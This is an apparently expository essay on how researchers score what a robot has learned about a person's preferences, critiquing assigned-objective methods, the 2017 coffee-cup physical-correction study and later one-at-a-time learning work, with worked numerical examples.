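# Measuring whether a robot has learned what a person wants when the person's true preferences cannot be observed

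## Why experimenters assign an objective before scoring what a robot has learned

In reward learning, a robot uses a person's behaviour to work out what that person wants it to do. In a standard example, a robot arm carries a coffee mug from a cabinet down to a table. A person sitting nearby thinks the arm is holding the mug so high that the mug will break if it slips, so she pushes the arm down. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that the arm should treat such a push as information about how to do the whole task, and so keep the mug low after she lets go.

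Even if the arm carries the mug lower from then on, an observer who measures the mug's height can't tell whether it is the height she wanted. A drop of ten centimetres might be half of what she had in mind, or twice as much. She may have stopped pushing because she was satisfied, or because her arm got tired. Asking her helps a bit, since she can say whether she is content. But the robot is trying to estimate something like how much ten centimetres of height is worth to her against a slower delivery, and she probably has no figure for that in her head.

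Because a person's true preferences cannot be observed, many experimenters choose an objective themselves, ask participants to pursue it, and use it as the ground truth for scoring the robot. Bajcsy and colleagues explained that they assigned an objective because each person might have a different internal one, which the researchers could not access directly. Most of the difficulty with this method is in establishing whether participants actually pursued the assigned objective.

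### Objectives, features and weights

An objective, or reward function, is a rule that gives every robot behaviour a score. (Some studies use a cost instead, where lower is better.) A trajectory, written ξ, is the full path of the robot's motion through one task. A feature is a measurable aspect of that motion, such as the mug's height above the table, and the weights are numbers that set how much each feature counts. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the common linear form, in which the score is a weighted sum:

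R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here θ is the list of weights and Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along the trajectory.

Two features describe the mug's path, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how low the mug travels (0 at cabinet height, 1 at the tabletop) and how long the path is. Path A is direct but high, with Φ(A) = (0.1, 0.3). Path B dips early and is longer, with Φ(B) = (0.8, 0.5). Someone who worries about breakages might have weights θ = (2, −1). She would prefer B, because A scores 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1 and B scores 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1. Someone in a hurry might have θ = (0.2, −1) and would narrowly prefer A, which scores −0.28 to B's −0.34.

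Losey and colleagues treat θ as a hidden quantity that only the person knows. They say it differs between users and can change between tasks, and even from day to day.

### Working back from behaviour to the objective

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually an expert's demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to Ng and Russell, who in 2000 gave two motives for it: modelling how humans and animals learn, and supplying a reward function to an artificial agent that must perform well in some domain. The problem has no unique solution because, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.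 In the extreme case, an objective that scores every trajectory the same makes any behaviour optimal.

People also make mistakes, so the robot needs some account of how choices relate to wishes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a preference query the options are the two motions on show. A demonstration is an implicit choice from all the motions the person could have made, and a push is a choice from all the pushes she could have given, which the robot translates into the trajectory each push implies. Their model of the person is that better options are exponentially more likely:

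P(ξ) ∝ exp(βR(ξ))

Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better option. With the weights (2, −1), she chooses path B over path A 77% of the time when β = 1 and 97% of the time when β = 3. When β = 0, she chooses at random.

The robot uses this calculation in reverse to infer θ from the person's choices. Suppose it considers only two candidates for θ, the careful (2, −1) and the hurried (0.2, −1), and initially assigns them equal probability. With β = 1, the careful person picks B with probability 0.77 and the hurried one with probability 0.485. After one choice of B, the robot's probability for the careful weights rises from 50% to 61%. After three in a row, it reaches 80%.

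Because β multiplies the weights, doubling every weight affects choices exactly as doubling β does. Researchers therefore cannot determine the overall scale of θ from choices alone, and have to fix it by convention before they compare two sets of weights. For instance, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) require the weight vector to have length 1 in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*.

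Jeon and colleagues derive this model as the description that assumes least about someone whose choices, on average, come within some margin of the best available reward; a wider margin means a lower β. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which calls the model the default in the field, derives it from axioms instead. One axiom is that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. This is a strong assumption for robot motions, many of which are nearly identical. Adding a near-copy of path A to the choice above lowers the model's probability for B from 77% to 62%, although the person has gained no real alternative.

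A robot with a wrong model of the person can infer a badly wrong objective. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person on a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. She looks only four steps ahead, so she sees just the bottom reward and walks to it. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. In that paper's experiments, using the wrong model did far more damage than differences between types of irrationality. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model of the person can produce large errors in the inferred reward. It also gives reason to expect smaller errors in typical cases. Under further assumptions, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, and in the paper's experiments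 better models fairly consistently led to better inferred rewards.

### From the assigned objective to the learned one

In a study with an assigned objective, the experimenter first picks the weights, θ\*. The participant listens to instructions or watches a demonstration and forms her own idea of what the experimenter is after. Call this the understood objective, θp. She acts on it and so produces feedback, from which the robot computes the learned objective, θ̂. The experimenter knows θ\* and θ̂ but never sees θp. The gap between the two known quantities splits like this:

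θ̂ − θ\* = (θ̂ − θp) + (θp − θ\*)

The first bracket is the distance between what the robot learned and what the participant was trying to convey. The second is the distance between her understanding of the objective and the objective she was assigned. A study can report only the left-hand side. The user study in *I Know What You Meant* (2020), for example, scores the robot by how far its average estimate of the weights is from the true weights.

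We can learn only a little from the total, as a small example shows. The weight on path length is fixed at −1, which sets the scale, and only the weight on carrying the mug low can vary. The experimenter has assigned that second weight a value of 2.

| What happened | θp | θ̂ | Robot's error (θ̂ − θp) | Instruction's error (θp − θ\*) | Total (θ̂ − θ\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant understood, and the robot misread her | 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
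| The participant misunderstood, and the robot read her correctly | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| The participant misunderstood, and the robot misread her the other way | 1.2 | 2 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

A robot that misreads its participant can get the same score as one whose participant misunderstood the objective, although a better learning algorithm would help only the first. If both errors occur and cancel out, the robot gets a perfect score for learning a weight that the participant was not trying to teach. If participants tend to underrate height, and designers tune the robot's settings to maximise its score against the assigned objective θ\*, the tuning will favour a robot that overreacts to pushes, because this offsets the participants' error.

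Another common score is regret, which is how much worse a behaviour scores under the assigned objective than the best available behaviour. It has the same ambiguity. A robot that inferred θp perfectly would still have some regret, because it would serve θp instead of θ\*. The rest comes from the robot's errors in inferring θp, and it can be negative. Regret can also be zero when a comparison of weights would show an error. If A and B are the only paths available, a robot that learned a weight of 1.2 instead of 2 still chooses B, the better path under the assigned objective.

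Some experimenters assume that their instructions convey the objective without error. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people teach a simulated robot to lay a table, showed them a picture of the correct arrangement, and assumed that they therefore knew the true weights. The picture shows where the fork, knife and cup belong, but not how much a misplaced fork matters compared with a misplaced cup.

In *CRED* (2026), a study of a method for choosing preference queries, the researchers told 25 participants to prefer motions that avoid passing over electronics. They intended this instruction to define the true weights. A few results on the tabletop task were outliers, and the paper suggests that some participants may not have followed instructions. The score alone cannot show whether a participant ignored the instruction or the robot inferred the wrong weights from answers that followed it. A conscientious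 participant could also have answered with a different ratio in mind, because the assigned weight on electronics was twice the weight on path length, and an instruction to avoid electronics does not by itself convey that.

Simulated people act directly on the weights that the programmer gives them, so θp equals θ\* by construction. But they usually choose according to the same Boltzmann formula that the robot assumes, so experiments with them do not test what happens when real people depart from it.

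It is also slightly unfair to call the gap between θp and θ̂ the "robot's error", because the person's feedback can be imprecise. A push meant only to lower the mug may tilt it as well. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody can attend to everything at once. A person teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen may steer well clear of the stove but do a poor job of keeping the blade away from bystanders. The learned weight is then wrong, even though she knows what she wants and the robot has recorded her motion accurately. θp can also change during a session. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what is rewarding while the robot watches, and criticises earlier methods for assuming that her way of acting is fixed.

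### Two risks with participants

A participant may understand the assigned objective but want something else. For example, she may know that the mug should travel low but keep nudging the arm upwards because she dislikes having it near her lap. A robot that interprets those nudges correctly will learn a blend of the assigned objective and her own preferences. Because she understood the objective, the whole discrepancy counts as the robot's error under the arithmetic above. She would pass a test of whether she understood the assignment, so such a test would not reveal the problem.

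The other risk is that the way the experimenter conveys the objective can shape the feedback, even when the participant has no contrary wishes. Someone who has just watched the arm follow the ideal path can push it back towards that path from memory, without considering how height trades off against length. Her corrections will probably be cleaner than those of a person at home who only vaguely dislikes what the arm is doing. If so, the study will overstate how well the robot would learn at home. Wording can matter as well. Merker and colleagues found that the robot recovered the reward better when it explained which features to look at with each question. Their method also changes how the robot interprets answers given after an explanation, so the improvement may not come entirely from people answering differently.

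Experimental economists dealt with a version of this problem decades ago. In the market experiments that Vernon Smith describes, the experimenter gives each buyer a schedule of how much money she will receive for each quantity of an abstract commodity. The experimenter then knows her demand because the schedule created it. This method depends on her wanting the money. A participant who watches a robot carry a mug and is told that it is carrying the mug at the correct height has no comparable reason to care about the height.

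Robot researchers have tried several ways to set a standard for scoring what a robot has learned. They can show participants the desired behaviour, as the coffee-cup study did, although many different weights share the same best trajectory. They can state the goals in words, which tells people what matters but seldom how much. They can teach participants an explicit scoring rule, in money or points, and test whether they understand it. Or they can let people keep their own preferences and use another standard, as in one task from *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), where participants marked their own goal at the start of each interaction.

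## Showing participants the desired motion: the 2017 coffee-cup study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested whether a robot arm that learns from pushes does its task better than one that only yields to them. They assigned an objective for each task and conveyed it by showing participants the motion that was optimal under it. Participants also saw the path the arm would take if left alone, and their job was to push the arm from that path to the optimal one.

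### From a push to a new plan

The robot starts with an estimate of the weights, θ̂, and plans the path ξR that scores best under it. Its controller then holds the arm to that path much as a spring and a damper would, so a person can push the arm aside but feels some resistance.

From the push, the robot works out a path that she seems to want. It takes the force at the moment of contact and spreads the effect along the planned path, so that neighbouring points bend too while the start and the end stay put. The result is the intended path, ξH. The robot adds up the features along both paths and shifts its weights by the difference:

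θ̂ new = θ̂ + α[Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)]

If the intended path is lower than the planned one, the robot increases the weight on carrying the mug low by an amount set by the learning rate α. It then plans a new path from the updated weights. It repeats this cycle at every time step while she pushes.

As in the earlier example, the robot chooses between path A (high and direct) and path B (low and longer), with the weight on length held at −1. It starts with a weight of 0 on carrying the mug low, so it follows A. A person's push then implies a path whose lowness is 0.4 instead of 0.1. With α = 2, the weight rises to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Path B now scores −0.02 and path A scores −0.24, so the robot switches to B, which is lower than the push alone would have taken it. Losey and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two obstacles. When a person pushes the robot away from the first, the new plan also keeps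 farther from the second, which the robot has not yet reached.

The rule has a probabilistic derivation. The robot treats her pushes as evidence about the hidden weights. Computing the ideal response to such evidence is far too slow for an arm that somebody is holding, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplify. The robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a spread of possibilities, and it never moves just to see how the person will react. It also assumes that she is more likely to intend a path if it scores well under her weights and stays close to the planned one:

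P(ξH | ξR, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξH) − λ‖ξH − ξR‖²)

This is the Boltzmann formula with a penalty for effort, whose size λ sets. To turn it into a proper probability, the robot would have to sum over every path she could have intended. The researchers replace that sum with an approximation around the planned path, after which the only part that depends on θ is θ · [Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)]. They add a bell-shaped prior centred on the starting weights θ̂₀, with variance α. After several observations, the best estimate is the θ that maximises

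Σ θ · [Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)] − ‖θ − θ̂₀‖² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ̂ = θ̂₀ + α Σ[Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)], which is the update rule applied once per observation.

The weight the robot learns therefore depends on the designer's α as well as on the person. With α = 4, the push in the example would have produced a weight of 1.2. The arm still moves as she wants because she watches it and keeps pushing until the path looks right. She would stop as soon as the arm took path B, leaving the weight at 0.6 even if the assigned weight was 2.

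The comparison robot ran the same program with the updating switched off. It yielded to a push and returned to its old path once the participant let go. Engineers call this impedance control, and Losey and colleagues describe it as the most common way for a robot to respond to physical contact.

### The experiment

Ten people aged 18 to 34 from the Berkeley community took part. All had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before. They practised on a task in which the arm passed too close to them, and then did three more tasks. In one the robot let the cup tilt, in another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it carried the cup over a laptop. Each run lasted 15 seconds. Every participant did each task twice with each robot, and the researchers balanced which robot came first.

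Participants had to get the desired behaviour with as little physical intervention as possible. They saw the original and desired paths beforehand so that they would understand the objective. In a 2021 account of the experiment, Losey and colleagues add that showing the paths also served to give participants a sense of the corrections they would need to make.

Participants applied less force to the learning robot (F(1,116) = 86.29) and spent less time in contact with it (F = 75.52), and its motion had a lower task cost (F = 21.85), with p < 0.0001 for all three. An F value compares the difference between conditions with the remaining variation, so a large one is hard to attribute to chance. The lower task cost matters because lower force alone might only have meant that people gave up correcting one robot sooner than the other and accepted a bad path.

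After finishing with each robot, participants rated it on seven-point scales. Higher numbers are better, so a high effort score means the robot took little work to correct.

| Rating | Comparison robot | Learning robot | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood how the participant wanted the task done | 1.70 | 5.10 | F(1,9) = 118.56 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | F(1,9) = 85.25 |
| Collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 | F(1,9) = 55.86 |
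| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | F(1,9) = 0.06 |

Only the last difference is negligible (p = 0.82), and a second predictability question, which asked how surprising the robot's responses were, showed no significant difference either. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning robot sometimes seemed to switch into another mode and then do things correctly. People could tell what the comparison robot would do next, although it did not learn from being pushed.

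### Ten people, 120 attempts

Ten participants did three tasks twice with each of two robots, making 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 120 attempts. The analysis had two factors, robot and attempt (first or second). Estimating the overall average, the effects of the two factors and their interaction uses four degrees of freedom, leaving 120 − 4 = 116, the second number in F(1,116). This implies that the analysis treated the attempts as 120 independent observations, although the paper calls it a repeated-measures analysis.

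The second experiment in Losey and colleagues' article, where the analysis did include a term for each participant, supports this reading. Twelve people rated four conditions, giving 48 ratings. Subtracting four for the factors and eleven for differences between people leaves 33, which matches the F(1,33) in the article. The same calculation for the first experiment would have left 107, not 116.

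Attempts by one person are not independent, because someone who shoves hard probably does so in all twelve of her attempts. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, point out that analysis of variance assumes independent observations, and they generally recommend a multilevel model for repeated measurements of the same participant. If the analysis leaves out the participant, it counts stable differences in strength as unexplained variation. Because everyone used both robots, this makes a real difference between the robots harder to detect. But people may also differ in how much the learning robot helps them, and the study has ten observations of that, however many times each person repeated the tasks. Ignoring this makes a false positive more likely.

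The result would probably hold if the analysis used one difference per participant. That analysis would have 9 degrees of freedom, as the ratings do, and an F of 21.85 would still give a p-value of about 0.001. But the F would also change, and the published totals don't show whether it would rise or fall. If all ten participants used less force with the learning robot, even a simple sign test would give p = 0.002. A larger worry is how well ten technically trained people from one university represent the public, which can't be resolved by recording 120 attempts from the same ten people.

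### What a perfect score would mean

The stated measure of task performance was the robot's total cost under the assigned objective, which in each task combined velocity with one other feature, such as the tilt of the cup. But according to a footnote, the researchers measured only the feature that participants had to correct, "for simplicity". They took the absolute difference between that feature's value on the robot's path and its value on the optimal path.

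The reported cost therefore left out velocity, even though the weights describe a trade-off between features. Suppose B is the path that participants saw, with a lowness of 0.8 and a length of 0.5. A robot that took a wandering path at the same average height, with a length of 0.9, would match B on lowness and get a perfect result. Under the assigned weights (2, −1), it would score 0.7, compared with 1.1 for B.

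The score also covers the whole attempt, including any time the participant was holding the arm. With enough effort, a participant could have dragged the comparison robot along the entire desired path and achieved a good cost even though the robot learned nothing. This is another reason to consider cost and force together.

The most serious gap is that high marks in this experiment are weak evidence that a robot has learned an objective. A machine that stored the demonstrated path and replayed it would have no objective, yet it would score perfectly on cost. Nobody would need to touch it, so it would also beat the learning robot on force and contact time. The learning robot did not replay the path, because it received only pushes and never the demonstrated path.

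A more realistic comparison is with a robot that changes its path when someone pushes it and keeps the change. Losey and colleagues tested this in simulation, on a task where the robot had to avoid carrying coffee over a laptop. The robot that learned weights avoided the laptop after four corrections and then followed the desired path on its own. The robot that stored the changed path needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person. This is useful evidence that learning weights can beat storing a path, but the simulated robot was just a point moving in a plane. In the experiment with people, the only comparison robot used impedance control and forgot every push. Hoffman and Zhao warn against unfair "strawman" baselines. Impedance control was standard practice, so it is hardly a strawman, and it is the right baseline for the claim that robots should stop ignoring pushes,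 though a poor one for the claim that they should learn an objective.

To test that claim, an experimenter could move the start and the goal after the lesson, allow no further pushes and watch what the robot does. A robot that replayed the old path would start and end in the wrong places, and one that had stored a bend would probably make it at the wrong point. A robot that had learned the right weight would still carry the mug low.

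Such a test would also expose wrong weights that happen to work on the original task. The robot in the earlier example learned a weight of 0.6 instead of 2 and still chose path B, as it would with any weight above about 0.29. Suppose a new start and goal offer a direct path of lowness 0.1 and length 0.3, and a detour of lowness 0.6 and length 0.9. With the assigned weight of 2, the detour scores higher, by 0.3 to −0.1. With the learned weight of 0.6, the direct path scores higher, by −0.24 to −0.54, so the robot would carry the mug high again.

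Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged that how and when to generalise learned objectives to new instances of a task remained an open question. They focused on finishing the current task properly, and the learning robot did change its remaining path in response to pushes. Losey and colleagues, however, give generalisation as a reason to learn a reward function. They say that a robot corrected towards one table will also move closer to a second. The experiment could usefully have tested this by adding a second table beyond the direct effect of the first push.

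### Copying the path and pleasing the researcher

Participants could push from memory, which matters for some conclusions but not others. Under the robot's model, a person chooses the push with the greatest long-term reward. Losey and colleagues' simulated person instead did something very like copying, guiding the robot back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far. The robot still learned, and the results were very similar when the researchers switched to a simulated person who followed the model. Copying an optimal path gives the robot much the same information as pursuing the objective that made the path optimal.

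However, the experiment provides little evidence about how the robot would cope with a person at home who has no path in mind, because the researchers showed participants the desired motion before they touched the arm. Someone at home may push the arm, see what happens and perhaps push it back.

What participants were trying to achieve is a separate question. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that people who volunteer for research want it to succeed and try to be a "good subject". He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to a participant, from campus rumours to the procedure itself. In one of his informal demonstrations, the experimenter asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, and they typically replied "Why?", while people who had first agreed to take part in an experiment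 replied "Where?" In another, subjects were given a stack of some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

An experimenter who assigns an objective without giving people a reason of their own to pursue it relies on their willingness to satisfy the researcher. Some roboticists openly exploit this willingness. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes a preliminary study in which the researchers asked participants to use their hands to keep a robot from falling off a table, expecting that the wish to satisfy the researcher would encourage physical contact. But participants who are willing to pursue an assigned goal may also help make the new algorithm look good.

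The hypothesis in the cup study must have been easy to guess. Participants did the same tasks with two robots, one of which kept undoing their corrections, and after each robot they answered questions about whether it had learned. Orne remarked that if someone takes a test twice with a treatment in between, "even the dullest college student" knows that the experimenter expects a change. Hoffman and Zhao recommend blinding the experimenter to the condition, which was feasible here in principle, but participants could not be blinded because they could feel the difference as soon as they let go of the arm.

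Force sensors do not remove the problem. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) describes a typing study in which believing that a keyboard was based on research raised participants' measured performance as well as their ratings. In the coffee-cup study, a participant who wanted to help could push the learning robot lightly and wait to see whether it learned, but push the other robot harder.

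Other evidence suggests that such effects are usually modest and hard to predict. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately manipulated explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues shifted responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, but the shift expected in a new study ranged from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 against it. Orne himself suspected that very obvious cues could backfire, because people who notice them try especially hard to be honest. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* found that telling participants the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study but not how they behaved. However, those 2,254 people took part online, without a researcher in the room or a robot that had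 evidently taken months to build.

The effect on the ratings of understanding was far larger than the effects in the meta-analysis. With ten participants, F = 118.56 means that the average difference between the robots was about 3.4 times the standard deviation of those differences. The meta-analysis uses a different measure, so the comparison is rough. The difference between the robots also has a simple mechanical explanation, since the comparison robot springs back whenever someone lets go and therefore takes more pushing. Demand characteristics may have exaggerated the results, but they are unlikely to have created them.

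Orne proposed checking for this with a pre-experimental inquiry, in which the researcher describes the procedure to people from the same population as the participants, shows them the materials and asks them to answer as if they had taken part. For the cup study, this would mean showing people the two paths, explaining that one robot learns and the other does not, and giving them the questionnaire. If their ratings were something like 5.10 and 1.70 without touching a robot, the real ratings would add little. Asking participants afterwards what they had guessed is less reliable because, as Orne noted, neither researchers nor participants want to find a reason to discard the data. *The good-subject effect* (2008) also found signs that such questions may fail to reveal what participants knew. Innes and Morrison (2020), in *Experimental studies of human–robot interaction*, looked for problems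 of this kind in 100 high-impact robot experiments and found that several were frequent.

Participants rated whether the robot understood "how I wanted it to do the task", but what they wanted was the motion the researchers had just shown them. The comparison robot's rating of 1.70 accurately reflects that it ignored their pushes, and the other robot's 5.10 means that it adopted the demonstrated path. Neither rating shows whether the robot could discover a preference that participants brought with them, so the paper's conclusion that they taught the robot to finish its task "according to their preferences" goes too far.

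### What the comparison robot controls for

Bajcsy and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. The same ten people used both robots, on the same tasks, with the same objective and after the same demonstrations. If participants slightly misjudged the height of the desired path or copied it from memory, they did so with both robots, and a bias that affects both equally cannot explain why one did better.

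The reply defends the comparative claim that the experiment tested. When people know what motion they want and push a robot towards it, a robot that updates its objective gets closer to that motion, with less force and less contact, than one that returns to its old plan. This claim seems secure, at least for simple tasks with one wrong weight and for people like the participants.

The reply does not support claims about the learning robot alone. An error shared by both conditions would still be an error in any estimate of how accurately that robot infers an objective. The reply also does not support claims about learning people's own preferences, because neither robot had to learn any.

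The comparison between the two robots also fails if the demonstration helped one more than the other, and there is reason to think it did. The learning robot applies what it learns from each push to the rest of the path, so a good early push saves several later ones, while a clumsy push teaches it something the person then has to undo. The comparison robot doesn't learn from either. People who have just seen the desired motion are likely to push well from the start, which helps the learning robot more. Its advantage might therefore shrink among people who are still deciding what they want, and after a confused push it could be more tiresome to use than the comparison robot. An experimenter could check by giving half the participants the demonstration and the other half only a goal in words, such as keeping the cup close to the table, and comparing the two robots within each half.

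The assigned objectives gave the learning robot another advantage. The researchers chose both the objectives and the features that the robot could learn about, so the robot could represent every correct answer. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) examines what happens otherwise. If a person pushes for a reason that matches none of the robot's features, the robot still changes its weights and learns something she never meant. For example, someone might push the arm away because its motor is noisy, and a robot that can learn only about height and velocity would wrongly infer a preference about one of those. The comparison robot would give way and return to its path without inferring anything. Participants with their own reasons for pushing could have produced such cases in the cup study, but the researchers had asked them to set those reasons aside.

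## Scoring several weights at once: the study of one-at-a-time learning

In each task of the coffee-cup study, the robot had only one weight to learn, so it never had to work out which weight a push was meant to change. With two weights, a push can be ambiguous. Someone who pushes down on a seven-jointed arm to lower a mug will probably also tip the mug a little, and the robot has to work out whether she meant to tip it.

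The same four researchers studied this problem in 2018. They compared a robot that learns from everything a push changes with one that learns about one feature at a time. They also scored the robots in many more ways than before, and which robot learned better depends on the score. Losey and colleagues describe the experiment in full in their 2021 article.

### Which part of a push was deliberate

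Suppose a push makes the planned path lower by 0.3 and the mug less level by 0.1, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Losey and colleagues call the update rule from the coffee-cup study all-at-once learning, because it adds the whole difference to the weights. With a learning rate of 1, the weight on carrying the mug low rises by 0.3 and the weight on keeping it level falls by 0.1. If the person tipped the mug by accident, the robot has wrongly learned that she cares less about spills. Its next plan may tilt the mug further, and she would have to push again to correct it.

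A one-at-a-time robot changes only the weight whose feature changed most. Here it would raise the weight on lowness by 0.3 and leave the other weight unchanged. The person can still teach it about both features, because at each time step the robot chooses again which weight to change.

This simple rule approximates a model of the person. The model assumes that she wants to change one weight, number i, and that an ideal push would shift the features in the same direction as a small change in that weight. Losey and colleagues write this direction as Jᵢ = ∂Φ(ξR)/∂θ̂ᵢ. Real pushes follow it only roughly, so the robot treats a change in features, ΔΦ, as more likely the better it lines up with Jᵢ:

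P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

The robot picks the i that makes the observed change most likely. It can't easily compute the derivatives while somebody is holding the arm, so the researchers assume that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature. Each Jᵢ then has a single non-zero entry, and the best-fitting i is that of the feature that changed most.

The assumption does not always hold. A mug that dips early usually travels farther, so a higher weight on lowness also changes the length of the path. The units also affect which feature "changed most". If the designer had measured tilt on a scale a quarter as wide, the same slip would count as 0.4 and the robot would conclude that the push was about tilt. Losey and colleagues deal with this by scaling the features to be equally sensitive.

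In simulation, the one-at-a-time rule helped only when the person's pushes were imprecise. The simulated person wanted the cup lower, and her pushes varied randomly around the ideal ones and tended to pull the arm towards her body. She had to correct the all-at-once robot in an average of 5.24 time steps and the one-at-a-time robot in 3.56. When her pushes were perfect, the two robots behaved identically.

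A one-at-a-time robot must still attribute each push to one of the features it knows about, even if the person pushed for another reason. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a more cautious robot, which estimates how well its features explain a push and learns less when they explain it badly. In one example, a person pushes to keep a cup upright. A robot that assumes its features explain every push changes its weight on distance from the table, while the cautious robot does not.

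### The experiment

Twelve people aged 18 to 30 from the Berkeley community took part, eleven of them with technical backgrounds. The arm took a cup from the participant and put it down on the table. In one task it carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Every participant did both tasks with both robots, in a two-by-two design. The objective's three features were the length of the path, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's angle.

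As in the coffee-cup study, the researchers chose the objective and showed participants the robot's initial path and the desired one. This time they also explained which features the robot's model included, how the two ways of learning differed, and which one the robot was using. They did not tell participants to teach in a particular way.

Most of the tests are reported as F(1,81), which is consistent with two attempts per person in each condition, although the article does not mention second attempts. The analysis included a term for each participant but does not appear to account for differences in how much participants benefited from one-at-a-time learning, so the p-values may be somewhat too small.

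In the list of measures below, θ\* is the assigned objective, θ̂ the robot's final weights and ξ\* the best path under θ\*.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | θ\* · θ̂ | higher |
| Regret of the learned path | θ\* · Φ(ξ\*) minus θ\* · Φ of the path the robot would plan with θ̂ | lower |
| Regret of the executed path | θ\* · Φ(ξ\*) minus θ\* · Φ of the path the arm actually took, pushes included | lower |
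| Single-feature difference | How far the path is from ξ\* on one feature, such as height | lower |
| Wrong-direction updates | How often a weight moved the opposite way from θ\* | lower |

The researchers also averaged the dot product over the whole run, measured how far the weights travelled before they settled, and recorded force and contact time.

### Why the right path can come from the wrong weights

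A small example shows how these measures can diverge. It uses costs, so lower is better, and regret is the cost of the robot's path minus the cost of the best path. Each path has two features, tilt and height. The robot can choose path A, which is nearly level but high, at (0.2, 0.8); path B, at (0.4, 0.3); or path C, which is low but tilts the cup badly, at (0.9, 0.1).

The experimenter assigns the weights (0.6, 0.8). Path A then costs 0.76, B costs 0.48 and C costs 0.62, so B is best. Suppose the robot instead learns (0.8, 0.6), which reverses the importance of the two features. The costs become 0.64, 0.50 and 0.78, and B is still best. The robot's regret is zero although its weights are wrong. It would choose B whenever the weight on tilt is between 0.4 and 2.5 times the weight on height.

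Now the arm moves to a new scene where it can take path D, with features (0.1, 0.6), or path E, with features (0.5, 0.2). Under the assigned weights, the cost is 0.54 for D and 0.46 for E, so the robot should take E. Under the learned weights, the cost is 0.44 for D and 0.52 for E, so it takes D. Its regret under the assigned weights is 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08.

The dot product of the assigned and learned weights is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, slightly below the 1.00 that an exact match would give. Unlike regret, the dot product reflects the error without a new scene, but it also rises if the robot makes its weights larger. Robots with five different sets of learned weights would score as follows, where "distance" is the straight-line distance between the assigned and learned weights.

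| Learned weights | Dot product | Distance | Choice and regret in the original scene | Choice and regret in the new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0 | B, 0 | E, 0 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 2.00 | 1.00 | B, 0 | E, 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.28 | B, 0 | D, 0.08 |
| (1.6, 1.2) | 1.92 | 1.08 | B, 0 | D, 0.08 |
| (0.352, 0.936) | 0.96 | 0.28 | C, 0.14 | E, 0 |

The dot product of the weights (1.6, 1.2) with the assigned weights is nearly twice that of an exact match, although (1.6, 1.2) leads the robot to the wrong path in the new scene. Distance, by contrast, gives (1.2, 1.6) a very poor score, although those weights always lead to the right choice here. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both weight vectors removes the effect of scale and gives the cosine of the angle between them. But the cosine doesn't measure how serious the consequences of a mistake will be. The weights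 (0.8, 0.6) and (0.352, 0.936) both have a cosine of 0.96 with the assigned weights, but they fail in different scenes.

Losey and colleagues scale the features to lie between 0 and 1, but they define their measure as the plain dot product and mention no rule for the length of the weight vectors. They take a high average dot product to mean that the robot's estimate points in the direction of the true weights, which follows only if the lengths are fixed. Large weights may also make the robot behave worse. In the article's simulations, the weight on path length stays constant while the robot learns the others. If the user study worked the same way, a robot with inflated weights on height and angle would take needlessly long detours, yet its dot product would go up.

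The example also shows a limit on what participants could have taught. Someone who has seen only path B can't tell whether tilt matters half as much as height or twice as much, so a dot product scores the robot against a ratio that nobody communicated to it. Testing the robot on a choice between D and E would be unfair for the same reason, unless the participant knew enough about the objective to teach it.

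### Where the scores disagree

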